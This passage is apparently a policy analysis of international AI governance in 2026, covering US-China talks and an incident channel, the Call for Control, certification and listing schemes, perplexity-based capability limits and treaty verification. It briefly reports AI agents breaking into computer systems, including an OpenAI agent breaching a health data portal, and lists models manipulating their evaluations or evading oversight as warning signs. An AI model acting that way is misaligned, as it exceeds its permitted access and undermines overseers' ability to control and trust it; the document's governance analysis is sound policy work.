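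The American position had not softened by the autumn. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States would reject any globalist plan to control AI, according to reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου*, a Greek article based on Wall Street Journal reporting. Kratsios told the UN the next day that rapid progress was no reason to constrain AI with new global governance structures. The United States held the 2026 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies. The G20's Carolina Principles of September are non-binding, and a White House official said that month that Washington would press members not to create new AI oversight bodies, as Stan (2026) reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*.

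Yet the same administration is talking to China about AI safety. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a November speech that the two governments expected to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". The Russian state outlet Sputnik quotes the speech in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

These positions are consistent if "global governance" means an outside authority over American companies, since neither non-binding principles nor a telephone line to Beijing creates one. Kratsios himself said he hoped AI would become an occasion for bilateral diplomacy. The testing talks are harder to reconcile, because if American and Chinese officials agreed on how to test a model for dangerous abilities, other countries would probably copy the method, and the two governments would have begun to write a global standard.

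American policy could also change. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections of 3 November, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. The new Congress may be friendlier to regulation, but it cannot force the president to negotiate a treaty, and the Senate can approve one only by a two-thirds vote.

### China wants the UN in charge

China has said since 2023 that the UN should have the central role in governing AI. Every state has a voice in a UN body, including the many developing countries with which China has close ties. China also builds its own institutions. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai, and a year later China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026).

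China's domestic rules are stricter than American federal law. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow rules on content and data. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. Another set of rules has required labels on AI-generated material since September 2025.

China's 2023 rules exempt organisations that develop a model without offering it to the public there, so they would not have covered a test like the one in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The Council of Europe's AI convention leaves the same gap because it largely exempts research.

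Voluntary promises fill a little of the gap. The 17 companies that signed the Chinese industry alliance's commitments in December 2024 include DeepSeek and Alibaba, neither of which signed the Seoul commitments. They promised to set up safety teams, attack their own models to find weaknesses, protect data and infrastructure, and be more open about what their models can do. Unlike the Seoul signatories, they did not promise to stop development if a risk passed a published threshold. They made these promises to a Chinese association, so foreign governments have no right to check whether they keep them, just as Beijing has no such right under the White House Accord.

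The Accord includes no commitments for China. The Chinese government would also learn very little from it about whether American developers are safe, because companies can keep their auditors' findings private. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, the Accord would not require the developer to tell anyone in China. It also gives Beijing no reason to think that American companies will slow down.

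China did not sign the September "Call for Control", even though the text proposes building on existing UN mechanisms. One possible reason is that the proposed institution would "enable verification", which could mean foreign inspectors in Chinese laboratories.

### How the two countries came to discuss incidents

American and Chinese officials held earlier talks on AI in Switzerland in 2024, which Xi and President Biden had authorised after meeting near San Francisco the year before. The Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls on chips, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being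 a trap".

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on one sentence in Peru in November 2024, that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. It probably changed little, since neither country is known to have planned to give that decision to AI. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, valued the agreement as a first step.

The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing AI talks with China until the spring of 2026, when the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to break into computer systems alarmed officials in Washington and Beijing. The South China Morning Post (2026) reported that Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May, and that China's foreign ministry confirmed afterwards that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue.

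The United States and China announced further cooperation on AI after Xi's visit to Washington in September. In statements quoted by ChinaTechNews in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), both governments promise a dialogue on risks and benefits and a communication channel for incidents. The main difference is that the White House calls the subject "super intelligence" and the Chinese text calls it AI.

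Trump played down the deal almost immediately. He told reporters that the United States was at least a year ahead and was "not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Before the summit, he had written that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (Khaleej Times, 2026).

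#### Does the channel work yet?

The direct alert channel between the United States and China for superintelligence incidents does not appear to be operating yet. Bessent said in his November speech that the governments were still establishing it, and EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described it as a proposal on 12 November. Neither government seems to have announced since then that officials can use it.

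The equipment for an AI incident channel between the United States and China would be easier to set up than the reporting rules. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told Voice of America (VOA), the US government broadcaster, that each country would first need a domestic system that makes large AI companies report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. California already requires incident reports from large developers, but no federal law does.

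Triolo thinks one likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's trigger would have covered many of the summer's intrusions, but Chan's might have covered none of them. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. If an agent did the same in China without damaging anything, the breach might meet Triolo's test but not Chan's.

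A hotline also helps only if the other government answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call with China's defence minister and Beijing refused. An AI hotline could fail in the same way, particularly if the country that suffered the incident suspected a deliberate attack.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

The presidents met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. They do not seem to have issued a joint text on AI, so the public has to compare separate accounts.

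| Source | What it reports about AI |
|---|---|
| Chinese readout | Both sides pledged greater cooperation |
| Xi, as reported by the state news agency Xinhua | The countries should coordinate against safety risks and keep AI under human control |
| Bessent, speaking to CNBC | Both leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions |

The first account comes from The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, which noted that the White House had not yet published its own account. The state-run Global Times reported Xi's remarks in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), and Rediff reported Bessent's in *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

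If Bessent described the conversation accurately, it went further than the Peru sentence, which covered only nuclear weapons. But his version is one side's spoken summary, and Xinhua's account of Xi's words does not mention military decisions. Governments that want to hold either president to the promise would have no agreed wording to cite.

The cooperation is narrow. On 16 November, in the same week, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips and servers. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Export controls had derailed the AI talks in 2024, but this time the presidents still met.

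### The countries that want more

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" on 21 September. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists 22 leaders who signed at the start, from the European Commission and 20 countries, including Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates.

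They asked companies for "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and for independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

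*World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) notes that the Call is not binding and names no threshold. The Call also uses the word "mandatory" in a request to companies, which is odd because only governments can make a test mandatory. But it is more ambitious about institutions than the Accord or the Paris Call. It proposes more of what Abbott, Keohane and colleagues call delegation, which has been low in every AI pledge so far.

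Stubb would personally like a UN body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, but he left the form open, partly to avoid losing governments that distrust the UN. The organisers also chose not to ask for a pause or slowdown, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). Even so, the United States, China, Britain, France, Italy and Poland were missing at the launch. Of the six governments that certainly signed the Paris Call, all but France had also signed this declaration, so the second declaration added few new governments.

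Reporter.gr observes that the countries pressing hardest for global safeguards mostly buy AI rather than build it. They risk less by supporting limits, which would mainly affect foreign companies. Some American developers also support limits. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both spoke at the UN in favour of international cooperation, and Amodei proposed a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

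Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the German civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, said that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on. He wants governments to enforce existing European law and laws against hacking, with prison for executives or fines in the billions, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. Governments could do this while negotiating an agreement, and a few prosecutions might make companies keener on clear international rules.

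Japan's government holds that states can share aims while choosing different methods, which is why it promotes the Hiroshima process and stayed out of the Paris Call. Its 2025 AI law contains no penalties. Japan could probably sign a declaration of principles in 2027, but it would find it harder to accept a text that prescribed one method of oversight.

### The meetings of 2027

The next large meeting is the G20 leaders' summit in Miami. NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* lists AI and emerging technologies as the summit's third main subject, after deregulation and energy, with the emphasis on innovation. The leaders' representatives were already discussing a draft declaration in early October, according to Kommersant's *На пути к саммиту G20 все идет по плану* (2026). The final text is unlikely to propose a new oversight body, given what the White House official said in September.

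| Date | Event | Why it matters for AI |
|---|---|---|
| 14–15 December 2026 | G20 summit, Miami | The United States sets the agenda |
| 10 January 2027 | US-China trade truce expires | A new trade dispute could interrupt the AI talks |
| June 2027 | AI summit, Geneva | It continues the series that produced the Seoul commitments |
| During 2027 | UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, New York | All UN members can take part, but Kratsios has accused it of spreading fear |
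| During 2027 | US presidency of the G7 | Washington can keep oversight off the agenda |
| 27–28 November 2027 | G20 summit, Manchester | Britain sets the agenda |

Støre hopes that Britain will take up AI when it leads the G20, but the British government does not appear to have promised this. An official familiar with its plans named debt and international finance as a likely priority, according to Reuters' *US does not invite IMF, World Bank heads to G20 summit* (2026). Britain has a well-regarded AI testing institute and hosted the first AI safety summit in 2023, so it would be well placed to convene talks. But the G20 works by consensus, so Britain would still need the United States and China to agree.

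Geneva is the better opportunity for a widely signed declaration, because Switzerland does not need every G20 member to accept the text. Governments that want stronger commitments could publish them separately.

### Is a voluntary text the most they will accept?

Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most that US-China relations allow. He added that China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder.

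The two countries' choices suggest that voluntariness alone is not enough. None of the texts below imposes safety rules on developers.

| Text or vote | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Signed | Signed |
| Paris AI summit statement, February 2025 | Refused | Signed |
| Declaration on military AI, Spain, February 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| UN vote to appoint a scientific panel on AI, February 2026 | Against | For |
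| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Signed | Signed |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | Not among the first signatories | Not among the first signatories |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign |

The United States and China both signed when a text described shared hopes or risks in general terms. They did not sign three texts that called for outside evaluation of models or human responsibility for weapons. Signing would have created no legal duty, so the content deterred them at least as much as the legal form. The change of US president also mattered, because the Biden administration had signed at Bletchley.

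Rival governments have also signed binding agreements that were narrow in scope. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union, while still enlarging their arsenals, made a binding agreement to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. Neither gave up an advantage in the arms race by agreeing, and each wanted the warning for its own protection. A similar duty to report AI incidents might be more acceptable to Washington and Beijing than a broad voluntary declaration that mentions evaluators.

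### Would a text loose enough for everyone change anything?

CeSIA's complaint that the Paris Call is too weak would apply even more to a text that the United States and China could both sign. Liu (2026), of the Council on Foreign Relations, describes how such texts work by comparing the two governments' accounts of the May summit. Both used the phrase "strategic stability", but Washington was promoting business deals and Beijing a doctrine. Liu calls this "mutually useful ambiguity". The two governments could also endorse "human control" of AI while meaning different things by it. Xi has not signed the Call for Control, although he uses nearly the same words.

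Some loose texts have still had effects. The Bletchley Declaration set no limits either, but the governments at that summit backed an international scientific report on AI safety, which researchers have since updated, and the meeting led to the Seoul summit. These results came from work that governments assigned to named people, and the declaration's general statements about risk would not have produced them.

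The US-China announcement of September is similarly vague about risk, but it provides for a channel and sets a date for the next exchange. Outsiders can therefore see that the channel was still unfinished in mid-November. They couldn't check a promise to keep AI under human control in the same way. If both countries sign a declaration in Geneva, its most useful provision may be a procedural one, such as a deadline for each government to name the office that receives incident reports.

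## What would an international agreement have to add to the pledges?

A government that restrains its own AI developers needs reason to believe other governments are restraining theirs. The pledges offer little assurance of this, because they are mostly promises about how companies will manage themselves. The White House Accord's four layers are still a useful starting point, since states could turn each one into something other states can check.

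### What the four layers lack

Before states could rely on companies' internal controls, they would have to agree which models and activities the controls cover, including models that a company uses only in-house. The agreement would probably exclude military systems. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a survey of national rules, left out defence and national security because AI laws frequently exempt them and governments often regulate them through unpublished documents. When rules are unpublished, outsiders cannot tell whether they exist.

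The controls would also need a limit that testers in different countries could measure in the same way, so an agreement would have to set the same test and pass mark for everyone. Companies' own frameworks already tie certain capabilities to certain safeguards, and Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) suggests that regulators could enforce such rules. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, requires safeguards before release for a model that could amplify existing routes to severe harm ("High"), and during development as well for one that could open unprecedented new routes ("Critical").

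The team that oversees these controls works for the company. A foreign government could place more weight on the team's findings if it had to keep records for a regulator and report serious incidents by a deadline, and if its members were legally protected from dismissal for doing so.

External auditors would need a qualification that other countries recognise, or each government would want to repeat the audit. But recognition would not be enough. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett, 2021) describes two common failures: a firm may earn a certificate without really doing what it stands for, or it may meet every requirement while the scheme still misses its goal. The chemical industry may be an example of the second failure, since certifying plants did not lower their emissions.

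The auditor currently reports only to a committee of the company's own board. Under an agreement, the auditor would report to a national regulator, which would tell other governments at least whether the developer had passed. If the developer failed, the regulator would have to penalise it, perhaps by fining it or suspending its licence. The agreement would also have to penalise any government that ignored a failure, and the main proposals differ most in how they would do this.

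| Design | What others would check | Consequence of failing |
|---|---|---|
| Certification of states | How well a country regulates AI | Lost trade in AI products and perhaps chips |
| Public listing | How well a country regulates AI | Warier investors, suppliers and customers |
| Conditional market access | Each model | No sales in the participating countries |
| Shared capability limit | Each model | A halt until developers reach a safety milestone |
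| International agency | Chips, large training runs and research | Whatever the treaty lays down |

### Certifying states

The most detailed plan for certification comes from Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. They propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. It would work in four steps:

1. The organisation sets minimum standards in consultation with regulators and companies.
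2. Each state writes the standards into its law and supervises its own developers.
3. The organisation checks that the state has adopted the standards and can reliably enforce them.
4. Certified states refuse products whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified country. They may also stop exporting advanced chips to that country.

In one version of the plan, states would license frontier models, the firms that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips. Data centres could not rent computing power to unlicensed firms. Trager and colleagues give an example threshold for models of 10^24 computing operations, a tenth of the figure in the EU's AI Act and a hundredth of California's. They expect regulators to adjust it, which would be difficult because cheaper computing brings more small developers above a fixed threshold, while better algorithms let a dangerous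 model stay below it.

Trade restrictions usually fail when each member hopes another will bear the cost of imposing them. Under the strongest version of this plan, a state would have to write the restrictions into its own law before it could be certified. They would then apply automatically, and politicians would have to act together to avoid enforcing them. Trager and colleagues concede that such an agreement would be harder to launch. If one large market left, others might follow, leaving a weaker agreement or none.

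The plan also tries to protect trade secrets. National regulators would inspect the companies, and the international body would assess only the regulators. This "firewall" is incomplete because the people who write the standards may need to know how efficient the best algorithms are. Trager and colleagues suggest copying the IAEA, which shows national intelligence to a few staff who have signed non-disclosure agreements. A state could also recommend a standard without explaining all its reasons. Trager and colleagues accept that leading states would still withhold some information.

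Smaller countries that could not afford an expert regulator could ask the organisation to monitor their firms, while keeping the power to punish them.

The import rule looks like the weakest part. A customs officer can't tell whether an engineer designed a car part with an uncertified model, and Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods. Members would also find the rule hard to keep if the main AI powers stayed out, and those countries have the least need to join.

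### Naming countries that fall short

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 created in 1989 to fight money laundering, is not based on a treaty and cannot fine anyone. Its 40 recommendations are not legally binding, yet governments around the world change their banking laws to meet them.

FATF and its regional partners send experts from other governments to assess each country. The experts check whether the country's laws match the recommendations and whether its system achieves 11 practical outcomes, then publish a report. FATF can put a country with serious weaknesses on its "grey list" while the country carries out an agreed plan. It puts the worst cases on its "black list" and calls on its members to protect themselves against those countries.

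Banks and investors impose much of the cost of grey-listing, and no foreign government has to decide to punish the country. A bank in Frankfurt that handles a payment from a grey-listed country may ask more questions, charge more or refuse the business. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduced a country's capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average.

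Trager and colleagues report that 76% of countries complied with the recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. The increase mainly concerns the laws countries have adopted, and FATF found that many countries still struggled to get results. Politics also affects the lists. FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but did not put Russia on either list at the time.

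An AI version would need private gatekeepers that react to a listing as banks do, most likely cloud companies, chip suppliers and insurers. A listing could hurt a country that hopes to attract data centres, but it would put much less pressure on the United States, because customers would still want American models.

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026), Shlomit Wagman, a former chair of FATF's Risk Group, proposes an AI pact for governments that do not trust each other. She suggests that the United States and China set aside privacy, censorship and military use, and concentrate on disasters that neither wants, such as losing control of systems that can copy themselves or evade oversight.

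Wagman would not have them negotiate a permanent speed limit. They would agree in advance on warning signs, and on which development work must slow or pause when the signs show that danger is approaching faster than safeguards can keep up. Her possible signs include:

- rapid growth in the research that AI does autonomously
- increasingly sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their evaluations
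- a sharp rise in dangerous biological or cyber capabilities
- an unusual increase in computing power
- development methods that leave people less able to see what the systems are doing

She accepts that perfect verification is impossible, and aims to make cheating detectable and the penalty large enough that states do better by complying. Suppose a state would gain 10 by continuing in secret, would keep that gain even if caught, and faces a 40% chance of discovery. It would comply only if the penalty for being caught were more than 25. With better detection, the other states could threaten a smaller penalty.

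Another state could see some of her signs more easily than others. A large increase in computing power may be visible from outside, but only the developer is likely to know how much of its research AI does or whether a model has tried to deceive its testers. The two governments would also need to agree on a definition of when safeguards are no longer keeping up, because otherwise each would decide for itself when it had to slow down.

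### Opening markets only to tested models

Under LaForge and Orr's plan for the middle powers' combined markets, these countries would judge each model rather than its home country, so they could start without the consent of Washington or Beijing. LaForge and Orr also propose that these countries share testing facilities, pool money for safety institutes and build a common system for reporting incidents. They want the group to agree on clear red lines for frontier development and a coordinated agenda for the Geneva summit in June 2027.

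Sharing the tests would help developers as well as governments, because a company could submit a model once instead of a dozen times. Small countries would get expertise they could not afford alone.

A developer might still refuse the tests. In 2024 Meta withheld an advanced Llama model from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. A developer might leave a country that supplied 1% of its revenue, but it would have a strong reason to submit if the combined market supplied a quarter. The group's members would therefore have to enforce the tests together, even though each could gain by admitting a popular new model before the others did.

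Testing would also take a larger share of small companies' revenue. A $2 million audit would take 0.02% of annual revenue from a developer earning $10 billion, but 20% from one earning $10 million. Governments could reduce the problem by exempting models below a threshold of computing power or capability, or by paying for small firms' tests. But an exemption based on computing power could miss powerful open-weight models that small developers had adapted using little of it, and taxpayers may object to subsidising AI companies.

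Tests before sale would miss models that developers use only internally, so the participating countries could also ask for evidence about how a company supervises those models. But that would be closer to inspecting the company than to testing a product.

### A shared limit on capability

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that developers agree on limits they would not cross until they could monitor their models better. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) recommends tracking progress with a shared measure, perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text.

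A language model predicts one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. To measure perplexity, researchers give the model text that it did not see in training and record the probability p that it assigned to each token that actually came next. For N tokens, the logarithm of perplexity is:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Lower scores mean better predictions. A model with a score of 0.99 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives OpenAI's published scores, which come from tests on the company's internal code. The last column assumes natural logarithms, as is usual.

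| Model or forecast | Log-perplexity | Equally likely choices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 |
| Model that began to resolve open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further "transformative" abilities | about 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 |

*Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (Exame, 2026) points out that the range in the last row is a forecast, not a proposed ceiling. Pachocki wants "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" (full passage quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Under his proposal, developers could cross a limit only after reaching a concrete safety milestone. His example of such a milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour.

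Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be or when it should start, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. He also did not say who would verify that developers had reached the milestone, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). No other developer appears to have agreed to the idea so far. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that Altman linked the idea to the Accord's promise to develop common standards.

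#### Would perplexity work as a limit?

Developers split text into tokens in different ways, which distorts comparisons of scores per token. Suppose two models predict the same 600-character passage equally well, with negative logarithms that add up to 117 for each. If one model divides the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 180, their scores are 0.90 and 0.65, and the second wrongly looks far more advanced. Dividing by the number of characters instead gives both models 0.195. Davidmanheim reports that OpenAI staff quickly replied that such an adjustment was easy and that they had not made a specific proposal.

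A more serious objection is that perplexity mainly measures pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Developers then improve the model through further training and by letting it reason for longer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. A perplexity limit set slightly beyond GPT-4 would therefore have allowed most of OpenAI's progress in those years. Pachocki acknowledges that reasoning raises capability without lowering perplexity, which is one reason he also wants other measurements.

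Developers could also game perplexity. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thinks a company could easily worsen a model's score without losing abilities the company cares about, and he would rather cap computing power. A member of METR's staff whom Mowshowitz quotes considers perplexity much better than computing power alone, because developers keep getting better performance from the same number of operations. Each measure misses something the other catches, so a serious agreement would probably need both, along with tests of dangerous abilities.

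Choosing the text used for measurement is also difficult. OpenAI cannot give its private code to rivals, and a public test would soon lose its value because developers could train on it. An independent body could keep a secret set of texts and run the measurement itself, but it would need access to each developer's model before release.

Publishing the scores lets rivals see OpenAI's progress more clearly, a disadvantage Pachocki judged acceptable. His essay is still a proposal to companies, although Mink, in *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*, reports that in September Pachocki had called for mandatory standards that auditors, governments or international bodies would enforce. Fauchet (2026), in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, suggests that leading companies agree on limits and how to verify them, then take that agreement to governments. The companies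 would need to satisfy competition law first.

### An agency with inspectors

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, has drafted a much stricter treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would limit the number of operations in a training run, track AI chips and verify how owners use them. They would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. People could keep using today's AI applications.

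In his talk on the proposal, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) describes an international body that would monitor development and enforce the bans. He acknowledges that its inspectors would struggle to distinguish dangerous AI work from harmless work. A method that makes training cheaper, for instance, could help a hospital as well as a company trying to build superintelligence. MIRI also concedes in its draft that new capabilities or development methods would make the limits less effective, though it judges them technically sufficient if states adopted them immediately.

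Such an agency would see far more company secrets than a body that certified states. Trager and colleagues give two more reasons not to copy the IAEA. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, its inspections verify the declarations of states without nuclear weapons, whereas an AI agency would have to inspect the leading powers. The IAEA also refers violations to the UN Security Council, where the response is highly political and may be too slow for AI. MIRI's supporters could reply that if superintelligence threatens everyone, a weaker body that leaves inspections to national regulators would fail in the countries that matter most.

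LaForge and Orr report that more than 30 political leaders have endorsed the idea of an international AI agency. The text leaders launched in September only asks governments to explore creating one, so their support does not extend to the bans MIRI proposes. The United States rejects even much weaker forms of global governance.

### What outsiders can and cannot check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that declared computing follows the rules, and they must find any large-scale computing that a state has not declared. The paper describes six sources of evidence:

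- functions built into AI chips
- taps on the network connections between chips
- sensors that record power use and similar signals
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Large training runs are the easiest to monitor because they need so much equipment. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a run of 10^26 operations would occupy 100,000 chips for 29 days. Modifying the model later with 10^22 operations would occupy 100 chips for about three days. A foreign government has a reasonable chance of finding the first site, but might never notice the second.

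| What another state wants to know | How it could find out | What makes this hard |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a large secret data centre? | Chip records, power use, intelligence | Developers may spread training over many sites |
| Did a declared data centre follow the rules? | Chip functions, network taps, sensors | The owner may disguise one kind of work as another |
| Are the reported test results true? | Repeat the tests under controlled access | The developer must protect the model from theft |
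| How does a company use a model internally? | Interviews, whistleblowers, logs | Internal work can look like service to customers |
| Has anyone made a small change to a model? | Mostly a tip-off | The change needs few chips |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that states could probably verify many agreements even if they needed to do so very soon, although the vast majority of verification methods still need years of research. States that want an early agreement would have to begin with more intrusive methods, such as inspections and interviews, which let foreigners see more, while engineers develop better ones.

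Some preparation has to start before a treaty is agreed. The same paper recommends that governments soon begin tracking existing chips and the chip supply chain, securing model weights, and developing data centres that rival states can both trust. Every year of untracked sales leaves more chips for inspectors to find later. Governments could also use much of this work for domestic regulation, even if negotiations failed.

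### Writing rules while the methods are still changing

A treaty that fixed today's tests in law could soon require the wrong ones. Karnofsky (2024) recognises this danger in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, but notes that waiting for mature methods could easily take decades. He recommends that companies adopt rough commitments early and keep revising them as they find problems. Fauchet expects that any AI standard would need review within a year or two.

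This approach is easier for a company than for dozens of governments, which may each need a parliamentary vote to amend a treaty. Cihon and colleagues suggest keeping the governance requirements stable and adjusting the technical ones as AI changes. A treaty could oblige every state to have a regulator, license large developers, require independent tests and report incidents. Test methods and numerical limits would go into annexes that a technical body could amend, as in civil aviation. States would have to protect the annexes against weakening as well as delay. Anthropic, for example, was free to revise its own policy and removed a promise to pause.

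Flexible annexes would also give more influence to whoever supplies the technical expertise. At present that is often the leading companies, which may favour rules that newcomers can't meet. Two of the twelve people who wrote the certification plan worked at Microsoft, which doesn't discredit the plan but shows why regulators, academics and smaller developers should have votes when the technical body sets a standard.

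A capability limit could have the opposite effect on competition. If the leading developers had to stop at the limit while others continued up to it, their lead would shrink. The leaders might therefore resist a limit unless governments could show that no rival would be allowed past it, but companies further behind, including many in China, might welcome one.
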